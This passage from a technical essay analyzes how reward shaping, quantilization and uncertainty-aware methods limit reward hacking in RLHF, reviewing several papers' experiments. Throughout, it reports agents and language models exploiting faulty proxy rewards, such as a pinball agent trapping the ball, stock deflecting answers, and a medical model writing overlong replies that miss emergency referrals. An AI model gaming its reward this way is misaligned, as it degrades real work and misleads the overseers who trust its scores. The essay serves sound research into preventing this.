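| Has an upper limit | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit only | Imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the proxy, depending on k and the limit |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitating the demonstrations |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee even when they have an upper limit. If that limit is c, the possible loss grows from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. For example, suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 1% have a hidden cost of 99. These cancel on average, so imitating the policy loses nothing, but a 1% quantilizer might return only the bad responses and lose 99. MIRI mentions a problem of this kind, in which ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Reward models underrate some good responses, such as correct answers that admit uncertainty,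 so the simple 1/q guarantee covers only part of their error.

*When to use quantilization* argues that the hidden part has no limit in either direction when an AI system performs fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences far in the future. Only imitation has a guarantee for such tasks. A limit is easier to defend for a narrow task such as summarizing a document.

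### Modest gains, repeated use and an unsafe reference policy

Quantilization limits how much more likely any response can become, whether good or bad. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000, so quantilizing can't do much for a task that the reference policy almost never gets right. It sacrifices little on tasks where quality varies more evenly. With normally distributed scores, the top 15% average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore gains 0.70 standard deviations of score but makes the possible hidden harm ten times as large.

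Repeated use is a harder problem, and MIRI's summary acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limits multiply, so three separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence a million times likelier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and quantilizing each token with q = 0.5 could make a 100-token response 2¹⁰⁰ times likelier, which is too large a limit to be useful. Quantilizing whole responses avoids this, but the same problem arises in long conversations and in tasks where an agent takes many steps. If each response does its harm separately, the total expected harm still grows by a factor of at most 1/q. It can grow by more when the harm depends on a combination of responses, such as a malicious program split across several innocent-looking replies.

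The guarantee also holds only relative to the reference policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but the paper then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If a tenth of the heap were rotten, a 10% quantilizer might return only rotten apples. If 30% of a reference policy's responses flatter the user, a quantilizer with any q below 0.3 could return only flattering responses.

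For language models, developers can partly address this by sampling the reference policy and checking the responses for failures, but they learn little about rare failures this way. If 10,000 responses contain no serious failure, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and a 1% quantilizer could still raise a rate of 3 in 10,000 to 3%.

Drawing and scoring many responses for every answer also takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to train a model that quantilizes directly. One of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called training such a model an open problem, in a comment on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought. The commenter also distinguished quantilizing from diminishing marginal utility, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

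### Tests

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the fraction q of human runs that scored highest on the proxy. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the proxy-trained agent did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
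|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the proxy-trained agents on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation only on Hopper. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. Video Pinball should have been the best case, because the theoretical guarantee applied only to that task. But it had only 380 human games, so the top 1% was about four games, and even the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q changed. The networks had probably not learned to reproduce the better games. Hopper had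 3,835 runs, and those with more forward lean tended to perform better, so imitating the top runs meant imitating better ones.

Direct tests of quantilization on language models are hard to find. The nearest evidence is that best-of-N's accuracy dropped at large N in experiments by Yu and colleagues. Drawing 512 responses and choosing at random from the top 51 would lower the limit from 512 to about 10, but it would take an experiment to show whether accuracy would hold up better.

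A training method with a nearly identical limit does exist. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each score with the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Under the reference policy, this quantile reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant Z of KL-penalized training is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). The largest density ratio at the optimum is then

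e^(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β)))

which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.1, a response at the very top becomes 10 times likelier, as with a 10% quantilizer. Below the top the ratio declines smoothly, to 3.7 at the 90th percentile and 0.07 at the median.

Matrenok and colleagues chose quantiles for a different reason, to know Z without having to estimate it. They calculate that with normally distributed raw scores and β = 0.1, estimating Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because Z depends almost entirely on extremely rare high scores. Their method raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter language model on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The reward in that experiment was the share of test cases passed, so the result isn't evidence that the method protects against a faulty reward model. In the chat experiments, which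 used a learned reward model, the method showed less bias toward long answers than DPO did. But REBEL, another method that uses reward scores without turning them into preferences, also avoided that bias, so the density limit is probably not the reason.

### LSC with a hard threshold

A reader of *When to use quantilization* asked in a comment whether its lesson is to use pass/fail grading, or at least to cap rewards. In KL-penalized training, the connection between such rewards and quantilization can be exact. The derivation below combines Wang and colleagues' training target with Taylor's quantilizer and appears in neither paper.

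Wang and colleagues aim for a policy proportional to π₀(y) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β), where π₀ is the reference policy and G = 1 means that a response is good. Suppose a response is certainly good if it scores at or above the 85th percentile of the reference policy's responses and certainly bad otherwise. The last factor is then 1 for the top 15% and 0 for the rest, whatever the value of β, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. This factor averages 0.15 under the reference policy, so the target is π₀(y)/0.15 for the top 15% and zero for everything else, which is exactly the 15% quantilizer.

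The real log-sigmoid changes gradually, which weakens the limit. Let u be any shaped reward that never exceeds b, and suppose that a share s of the reference policy's responses have a shaped reward of at least a. Those responses alone make Z at least s · e^(a/β), so at the optimum

π(y)/π₀(y) = e^(u(y)/β)/Z ≤ e^((b − a)/β)/s

For LSC, b is 0. The shaped reward is log ½ at the reference score, and 15% of responses score at least that high, so no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of 2^(1/β)/0.15. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so its limit is e^(1/β) regardless of the reference score. The table compares these limits with those for other rewards, placing any threshold at the 85th percentile.

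| Reward | Concave? | Limit on the density ratio | At β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the threshold | Yes | 1/0.15 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Pass/fail: 1 above the threshold, 0 below | No | 1/0.15 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| LSC | Yes | 2^(1/β)/0.15 | 13 | 6,800 |
| Sigmoid | No | e^(1/β) | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Quantile reward | Not in general | 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))) | 1.6 | 10 |
| log(1 + z) above the threshold, 2z below | Yes | None in general | – | – |
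| Raw score | Yes, a straight line | None in general | – | – |

The rewards have different scales, so the strength of optimization at a given β varies between rows. The limits are also worst cases. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest ratio LSC can produce is about 3.4 at β = 1 and 280 at β = 0.1.

The limit comes from the reward's upper bound together with the KL penalty, not from concavity. Pass/fail grading and the sigmoid have a limit even though they are not concave, and the logarithm has none even though it is. Without the penalty, the optimal policy under LSC always gives the top-scoring response, however flat the curve is there. A hard ceiling makes all responses above it equally good, but only the KL penalty leads the policy to spread probability among them as the reference policy does.

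### What the limit is worth in practice

Like the quantilizer's guarantee, these limits hold however wrong the reward model is. With β = 1, LSC gives the one-in-a-million response that scores 20 by mistake a probability of at most 0.0013%, compared with 99.8% under raw scores. This limit holds even if every member of an ensemble shares the error. But the limits protect only against responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and they weaken quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the LSC limit does not constrain any response that the reference policy produces more than once in 6,800 tries.

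The limit also depends on where the reference score is set. If a poor estimate sets it so high that only 1% of responses reach it, the LSC limit at β = 1 rises from 13 to 200. With two dimensions and both references at the median, the limit is 2^(2/β)/s, where s is the share of responses that reach both references. At β = 1, this limit is 16 if the scores are independent and higher if they conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in Wang and colleagues' initial model.

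Wang and colleagues needed a smaller KL coefficient with LSC than with raw scores to move equally far from the reference policy, and a smaller coefficient loosens the limit. In one comparison, their models had a KL divergence of about 14. Since KL is an average of log density ratios, some responses must have become at least roughly e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times likelier. A 15% quantilizer has a KL divergence of only 1.9. Large ratios can come from harmless changes of style, so they are not proof that anything went wrong. But a quantilizer-like limit can hardly explain any benefit that LSC has at that distance.

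These limits apply to the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. Each training update changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so a rare response can become far more likely than its own reward would justify. GRPO's normalization also changes the effective β from prompt to prompt, so a limit calculated from the nominal β may not hold.

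## Experiments that shape a single score

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so only experiments can show whether shaping helps in practice. Explaining a gain is harder, because in most experiments shaping simultaneously changes how far the language model moves from the reference policy, which prompts it improves on, and how noisy its updates are.

### Raw and shaped scores at the same divergence

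In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested LSC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For each quality, they trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half the data and used the other half to train a small PaLM 2 language model with PPO. They repeated the 20,000-step runs with different KL coefficients to compare raw and shaped rewards at equal KL divergence.

Two judges evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model, which counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the reference policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a prompted PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with a random one from the reference policy. LSC had the higher win rate at every divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness and with both judges.

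The models being compared had moved equally far, which rules out the simplest form of the weaker-optimization explanation. LSC needed a weaker KL penalty to reach that distance. In the helpfulness runs, the smallest coefficient was 0.020 with LSC and 0.088 with raw scores.

LSC's win rate does not establish that it corrected errors, because shaping tends to raise the win rate even when the reward model is perfect. The raw-score optimum has the highest average score possible at its divergence, since a policy with a higher average at the same divergence would also do better on the KL-penalized objective. With perfect scores, then, shaping can only lower the average at a given divergence. But a win rate counts whether a response beats a threshold, not by how much, and LSC mainly rewards improvement in responses that are still below the threshold. For helpfulness, the evaluation threshold was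 the same 85th percentile that served as the reference score in training. The score distributions at matched divergence fit this account, since LSC produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones.

Other results bear more directly on reward model error. Wang and colleagues grouped responses by proxy score and compared those scores with the larger reward model's. The proxy overstated quality less after LSC training, most visibly among the highest scores. LSC also reduced two shortcuts seen with raw-score training. Training for helpfulness had produced many answers in the form of lists, and training for harmlessness had led the model to give much the same answer to different questions, advising the user to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. However, Wang and colleagues found the second shortcut by analyzing the raw-score model's answers, so their count would miss a shortcut that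 only the LSC model used. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the proxy, so comparing the two could not reveal a bias in the labels.

In their ablation, neither centering nor the log-sigmoid helped alone. This result is relevant to the steadier-training explanation because centering reduces the variance of training updates, and the log-sigmoid has a ceiling with or without centering. If either effect were enough, one of the two partial versions should have improved on the raw score. The test covered only helpfulness.

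### Similar peaks, different endings

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (latest revision January 2026), has the broadest comparison. They built both the language model and the reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences was about 70%. They ran PPO for one pass through about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005 for every method.

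Min-max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Mean–deviation scaling subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation. Weight averaging combines five reward models, trained on the same data with different learning rates and seeds, into one network. The length-head method trains the reward model with a separate output for length, then discards that output. The win rates in the table are length-adjusted and measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for both benchmarks.

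| Reward | Win rate after one pass | Win rate at best checkpoint | MT-Bench after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 1.93 |
| Mean–deviation scaling | 0.03% | 69.9% | 1.51 |
| Two-sided clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% | 1.26 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% | 4.82 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% | 5.06 |
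| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% | 4.73 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 69.4% | 1.45 |
| Reward model with a length head | 0.0% | 69.0% | 1.36 |

The final results range from complete collapse to a clear improvement, but the best checkpoints all score within about 3 points of each other. That spread may be mostly noise, because Fu and colleagues chose each best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set of at most 256 prompts, and the sigmoid's best checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower on AlpacaEval than its final one. According to the abstract, the sigmoid leads its competitors by at least 5 points, but its final lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.

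A developer who stopped the raw-score run at the right time would therefore have had a model about as good as any other in the table. With the sigmoid, the timing matters much less. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does not raise peak performance, and they expect any method to fail eventually if training continues long enough. If shaping made the reward more accurate from the start, it would probably have raised the peak. The equal peaks fit better with a hedge against errors that become important only late in training, but slower or steadier training would explain them equally well.

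Min-max scaling helps to separate these possibilities because it is linear and so doesn't flatten high scores, yet it performed almost as well as the sigmoid after one pass. Mean–deviation scaling is also linear, but it collapsed. The two differ mainly in their divisor. Min-max scaling divides by the range, which for a large set of scores is several times the standard deviation. If the range were 20 points, training on min-max scaled scores with a KL coefficient of 0.005 would have the same optimum as training on raw scores with a coefficient of 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in raw-score training. Much of the benefit in the first pass may therefore have come from making the reward smaller, regardless of its shape.

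A smaller reward can also steady the critic, the network that PPO trains alongside the language model to predict the reward a response will receive. PPO uses the gap between the actual and predicted reward to decide how to change the language model, so a poor critic produces erratic updates. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was lower and more stable with the sigmoid than with raw scores. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their experiments used γ = 1, where this bound is infinite, but the variance still can't exceed one quarter because the sigmoid gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a response.

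The experiment with weight-averaged reward models comes closest to comparing shaping with an ensemble. *PIRA* (2025) describes weight averaging as smoothing the reward and keeping it stable when responses shift away from the training data. Averaging the weights produces a single model, with no disagreement to penalize, so the comparison does not test a lower confidence bound. The five models also shared a pretrained base, and Eisenstein and colleagues found in their experiments that sharing a base gave less protection than separate pretraining.

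### The score at which quality falls

Some of Fu and colleagues' results support the hedging explanation. With raw scores, mean–deviation scaling, clipping and LSC, the win rate began to fall once the average proxy reward reached about 6. The runs with min-max scaling and the sigmoid stayed below that level and showed no such decline. In a separate test, capping the raw score also reduced the damage, and a lower cap reduced it more.

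Fu and colleagues also checked the reward model's calibration. The Bradley–Terry probability that a response beats a reference response roughly matched the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, after which the win rate dropped sharply. This happened with every shaping method except the sigmoid, which kept the probability from rising much above 0.8. The drop is what one would expect if the reward model were least reliable at its highest scores.

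A high average score and a large distance from the reference policy develop together during training, and either could cause the decline. The ceiling test does not separate them, because a ceiling also reduces the incentive to move away from the reference policy. Also, the sigmoid still has a slope of 0.16 at a probability of 0.8, where the lead is 1.39 points, compared with 0.25 at a lead of zero.

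A shifted sigmoid is better evidence that the position of the flat part matters. The function σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the lead over the reference response, has the same limits of 0 and 1 as the centered sigmoid. But it is almost flat at the start of training and steepest at a lead of 3, where its slope is 0.75, compared with 0.05 for the centered sigmoid. With the shifted version, the model learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward. This suggests that the reward must not only be bounded but also flatten before the model reaches the highest scores, either because those scores are wrong or because the model has moved too far by then.

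The same reasoning may explain why LSC did badly. Its reference score was the 85th percentile of the reference policy's responses, while the sigmoid's came from ordinary samples. If scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, a typical response at the start has a slope of 0.89 under LSC and 0.25 under the sigmoid. After an improvement of 3 points, the slopes are 0.28 and 0.05, so LSC still rewards further gains about six times as strongly. Because both used the same KL coefficient, LSC optimized the reward more strongly. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the coefficient to compare models at equal divergence, which may be why LSC looked better in their tests. LSC's MT-Bench score, 4.82 after a full pass, had also declined much less than the raw-score model's.

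When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes for the sigmoid, min-max scaling and weight averaging, only the sigmoid kept its win rate. Min-max scaling had apparently only delayed the decline, and the sigmoid's flattening made a difference once training ran longer. They did not match the runs by KL divergence, so the sigmoid may have lasted longer only because it changed the model less.

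### Training without a critic

GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it has no critic. When Fu and colleagues switched from PPO to GRPO with the same kind of reward, even raw scores caused no overoptimization, and the sigmoid was only slightly better late in training. They suggest that this is because GRPO has no critic. If they are right, shaping helped PPO mainly by making training steadier.

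Other experiments show that a model trained without a critic can still exploit its reward. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator's reward kept rising after its images began to deteriorate at around step 160. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny differences between nearly equal scores into large updates.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in language models trained with Dr.GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold reward model compared its summaries with human ones. The win rate rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. In a single run where the reward model was retrained on the language model's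 new responses during training, the final win rate was 57.6%, which suggests that reward model error was the main cause of the decline.

In the GRPO runs of Fu and colleagues, proxy reward and win rate declined together late in training. The optimizer had stopped increasing the proxy reward, so there was little opportunity for overoptimization. The critic probably worsened overoptimization in their PPO runs, but overoptimization can also occur without one.

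### Discounting unreliable updates

Ono and colleagues propose a remedy that uses an estimate of how reliable the reward model is on each response. A response's advantage A is its score minus the average score for its group. Training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign of A pushes the model in the wrong direction.

The reward model computes each score as a weighted sum of features h from its last hidden layer. Let h̄ be the group's average features. The smallest change in the weights that could reverse the sign of A is then

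Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A small Δ means that the score is close to average or that the response has unusual features. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a chosen quantile of Δ in each batch. The least reliable responses, those with Δ below ε, therefore get a negative multiplier, which reverses their updates.

The result is a lower confidence bound on the advantage, A − ε‖h − h̄‖, when the advantage is positive, and an upper bound, A + ε‖h − h̄‖, when it is negative. SignCert-PO therefore makes conservative updates in both directions, whereas a pessimistic reward would lower the scores of uncertain bad responses even further.

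The table gives final win rates against reference responses. BSPO keeps training within the range of responses the data cover, and AdvPO is Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three with an uncertainty penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
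| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the paper's six settings, though only narrowly in some. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where it did no better than Dr.GRPO. On the Pythia task it peaked at 62.1%, about 6 points above Dr.GRPO. Unlike the methods that Fu and colleagues compared, it raised peak performance as well as making good performance last longer. It still needed a KL penalty, and both it and Dr.GRPO collapsed when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001.

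On the Pythia task, training with explicit pessimism, in the form of an ensemble of three reward models with an uncertainty penalty, made the language model worse than it was before training. These reward models were smaller than those used by the other methods, but an ensemble of full-sized ones reached only 5.9%. Coste and colleagues had found that a similar penalty reduced overoptimization, so its value depends on the setup.

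Ono and colleagues did not test a shaped reward, but one of their ablations is close to one. They replaced Δ with a quantity proportional to |A|, which removes all information about a response's features. The method then moves every advantage toward zero by the same amount and reverses the sign of the smallest ones. This version reached 54.3% on the Pythia task, so transforming the scores alone accounted for about 85% of the method's improvement over Dr.GRPO.

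That transformation is nearly the opposite of concave shaping. It gives less weight to scores near the group average and leaves extreme ones almost intact. PF-PPO, a baseline in *GEOALIGN* (2026), similarly discards responses with intermediate scores on the grounds that they are often the least reliable. Both this approach and concave shaping can be justified, because they address different errors. Small random errors easily change the sign of an advantage near zero, while a systematic error can give a bad response one of the highest scores in its group. SignCert-PO could miss a systematic error if the advantage was large enough. Its success suggests that errors near the group average did much of the damage on this task, and concave shaping offers no special protection against those.

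### The best reward within fixed limits

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models reward shaping as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The designer first chooses a reward between 0 and B for every response. The language model then adopts the optimal policy for that reward under a KL penalty. The designer aims to maximize the user's average utility under the resulting policy, and the best reward for doing so may differ from the utility itself.

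Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

The best reward turns out to be pass/fail. If u(y) is the utility of response y, π the trained policy and U its average utility, then raising the reward r(y) slightly changes U at the rate

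∂U/∂r(y) = π(y) · (u(y) − U) / β

Raising a response's reward therefore helps if the response is better than the policy's average, and hurts otherwise. The designer should give B to every response above the average utility of the resulting policy and 0 to every response below it.

If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference policy, this condition puts the threshold at √k/(1 + √k), where k = e^(B/β). The threshold is then at the 62nd percentile for B/β = 1, the 85th for 3.5 and the 99th for 10. A good reference score depends on how strongly the reward can influence the model, so a fixed percentile will not suit every KL coefficient.

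The flat top comes from the limit B on the range of rewards, not from error in the reward model, since the theorem assumes that the designer knows every utility exactly. If the KL divergence were fixed instead, the raw utilities would be the best reward, by the earlier argument for perfect scores. Only B protects against a faulty reward model, by preventing any response from becoming more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was.

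In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced the pass/fail reward with a sigmoid around the threshold. They estimated the threshold from 10 samples or candidate tokens. They tested the sigmoid with two methods that use rewards to steer a language model as it generates text, without changing its weights. One method, ARGS, adds the reward model's score for each candidate token to the language model's own score for that token. In the first test, on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average reward was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with raw scores and 3.33 with the shaped reward.

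Those comparisons used the same reward model to steer the text and to evaluate it, so they cannot reveal overoptimization. GPT-4 rated the shaped version at least as good as the raw version in about 67% of comparisons, averaged over all the tests. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also produce it if a third of the comparisons were ties.

An additional experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues is more informative about the cause. As they steered more strongly with raw scores, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unsteered ones fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5, and especially at 2, lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings. The steering method, ARGS, involves no critic and no training, so steadier training cannot explain this benefit. Weaker optimization remains a possible explanation, because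 steering with raw scores at the lowest strength tested did not cause this drop in ratings.

They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the steering reward and measured the result with the original, noiseless reward. In the first test, the noise lowered the shaped reward's result from 3.33 to 3.31 and the raw reward's from 3.23 to 3.14. In the second, the shaped result did not change and the raw one rose from 3.26 to 3.31, so differences of this size may be chance. When a different reward model evaluated the text, shaping kept an advantage in all three tests. The advantage was smallest for the pair of reward models that agreed on the best of 10 responses for 20% of prompts.

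### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares concave shaping with explicit pessimism at the same KL divergence, using a reward model whose errors are known. Fu and colleagues tested shaping against weight averaging but not against an uncertainty penalty. Ono and colleagues tested several kinds of pessimism but no shaped reward. The noise experiment had a known error, but that error was independent from one response to the next, and the experiment didn't include a pessimistic method.

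Such an experiment could start from a gold reward model's scores and add a different error in each condition. Depending on the condition, the ensemble members would each get their own version of the error or all share the same one. The table shows what the earlier analysis predicts for the average gold reward, compared with raw-score training at equal divergence.

| Error added to the gold score | Concave shaping | Lower confidence bound from an ensemble |
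|---|---|---|
| None | No gain, unless training is steadier | No gain |
| Inflates only the highest scores, in every member | Gain | No gain, because the members agree |
| Inflates unfamiliar responses at every score, differently in each member | Little gain | Gain |
| Inflates poor responses to a middling score, in every member | Little gain | No gain |

The first row is the most important test, because any benefit from shaping with the gold reward cannot come from hedging. The outcome has to be the average gold reward, because a win rate would favor shaping even without any error. Running each condition with both PPO and a critic-free method would show how much of any gain in the first row came from a steadier critic.

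## Experiments that combine several dimensions

When developers score several qualities of a response separately, concave shaping also limits compensation, in which a high score on one quality makes up for a low score on another. Developers might want this limit because the high score may be wrong, in which case shaping is a hedge against error. They might also want it when every score is right, because extra detail, for example, cannot make up for a missing warning. If such trade-offs are the main problem, limiting compensation should help even when the scores are exact, and most on tasks where every quality is essential.

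### Gridworlds with exact rewards

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested their loss-averse functions on simulated agents in small gridworlds. In one gridworld, an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile. Each step on the food tile adds 0.10 to its food reward and subtracts 0.09 from its drink reward. The sum rises by 0.01 per step, so an agent that adds the two rewards can stay there forever while its drink total keeps falling. The agent trained on the plain sum settled on one resource to avoid the cost of moving. Agents trained with SFELLA, or with an exponential function equivalent to ELA, collected both.

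The simulator calculated every reward exactly, so the concave functions had no errors to correct. They helped because extra food does little to make up for a lack of drink.

A third tile provided gold. When the researchers raised the gold reward to 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent collected 413 more units of gold over the last 5,000 steps than the agent with the exponential function, and gave up only a little food and drink. The exponential agent collected less gold because its function, unlike SFELLA, has a ceiling, which makes further gains nearly worthless.

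The results were less clear when one objective was a task and the other was avoiding side effects. In one test, an agent had to deliver bottles without leaving any on the floor. SFELLA was compared with a threshold method, which optimized the task only once the side-effect score was acceptable. SFELLA made fewer mistakes during learning, but both methods performed equally well by the end. When the researchers rescaled the side-effect reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA did better than the threshold method in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. It did badly on a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers hoped that balancing several measures would keep an agent from exploiting any one of them, but they did not test this.

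### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of two LSC rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The sum follows from defining a good response as one that is good on both dimensions. They used the same language model and reward models as in their single-score experiments, with prompts only from the helpfulness dataset. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried nine weightings and reported the best, which put 50% of the weight on helpfulness for best-of-N and 60% for reinforcement learning. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the reference policy's median on both dimensions.

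The shaped sum won more often with both methods. Best-of-N, with N up to 191, is the more informative test. Shaping a single score cannot change which response best-of-N selects, so any difference must come from how the two scores combine. Best-of-N also involves no training, so steadier training cannot explain the result.

In reinforcement learning, the shaped sum already outperformed the raw sum at low KL divergence. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the logical AND, because a model so close to the reference policy has had little opportunity to exploit its reward. At high divergence, the models trained on raw scores got worse and the advantage of shaping grew much larger, which the researchers attribute to less exploitation. With shaping, a response's two scores were often similar, while with the raw sum one was often much higher than the other.

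The low-divergence result shows that shaping produces more responses that are acceptable on both dimensions, but not that people prefer those responses. Suppose one response scores 3 points above the median on helpfulness and 1 point below it on harmlessness, while another scores 0.8 above the median on both. The raw sums are 2.0 and 1.6, which favor the unbalanced response. The LSC sums are −1.36 and −0.74, which favor the balanced one. The evaluation applies the same logical AND as the training reward, so only the balanced response counts as a win. Shaping would therefore have an advantage on this measure even if the reward scores contained no errors.

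The high-divergence result is better evidence of a hedge, but it combines two effects. LSC limits compensation between scores and also flattens each score, and flattening alone had already helped in the single-score experiments. Training on a soft minimum of the raw scores would help separate the two effects. A soft minimum limits compensation but keeps rising when both scores rise together, so it would not discourage the model from pushing both to extremes.

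### Twelve principles and seven formulas

Williams compared the widest range of combining functions and found no difference between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each one. Seven functions then combined the scores into a reward for PPO:

- a weighted sum
- the minimum
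- the softmin-weighted average
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance
- a low quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the geometric mean

For GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, all seven versions did much better than training on a single preference model, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. Six were also about equally accurate at predicting human preferences in existing data. Williams left the seventh, the variance penalty, out of that comparison.

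The minimum did not beat the weighted sum, as it should have if compensation had been a serious problem in this experiment. Correlation between the principles may explain this, since some were fairly strongly correlated. When scores rise and fall together, few responses are excellent on one principle and terrible on another, so most reasonable formulas rank responses in much the same way. The judge's overall preference may also have allowed compensation, in which case a model would not have been rewarded for avoiding it. The language model was also small and may not have found the responses that the formulas rank differently.

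In an ensemble, the variance penalty targets uncertainty. Here the scores measured different qualities, so a large variance could simply mean that an answer was detailed but not concise. With a coefficient of λ, the penalty also means that raising any score that is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean lowers the total.

Avoiding sycophancy was almost certainly at odds with the preference data. When Williams fitted the weighted sum to human choices, it was the only principle to get a negative weight, because the preferred responses were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Keeping the principles separate lets a developer see such a bias and change the weight. The developer cannot determine the right weight from a formula that protects the lowest score.

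### A checklist that rewards worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) isolates compensation by changing how the criteria are combined but not their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each training prompt had a rubric, usually of 20 to 30 criteria. A language model judged which criteria the response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

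They evaluated the results with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on detailed, question-specific criteria similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. A different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

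Training the 4-billion-parameter model on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of this drop occurred in the first 50 of 300 training steps. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria that applied.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the reward. Scores for the trained models are averages over three runs.

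| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
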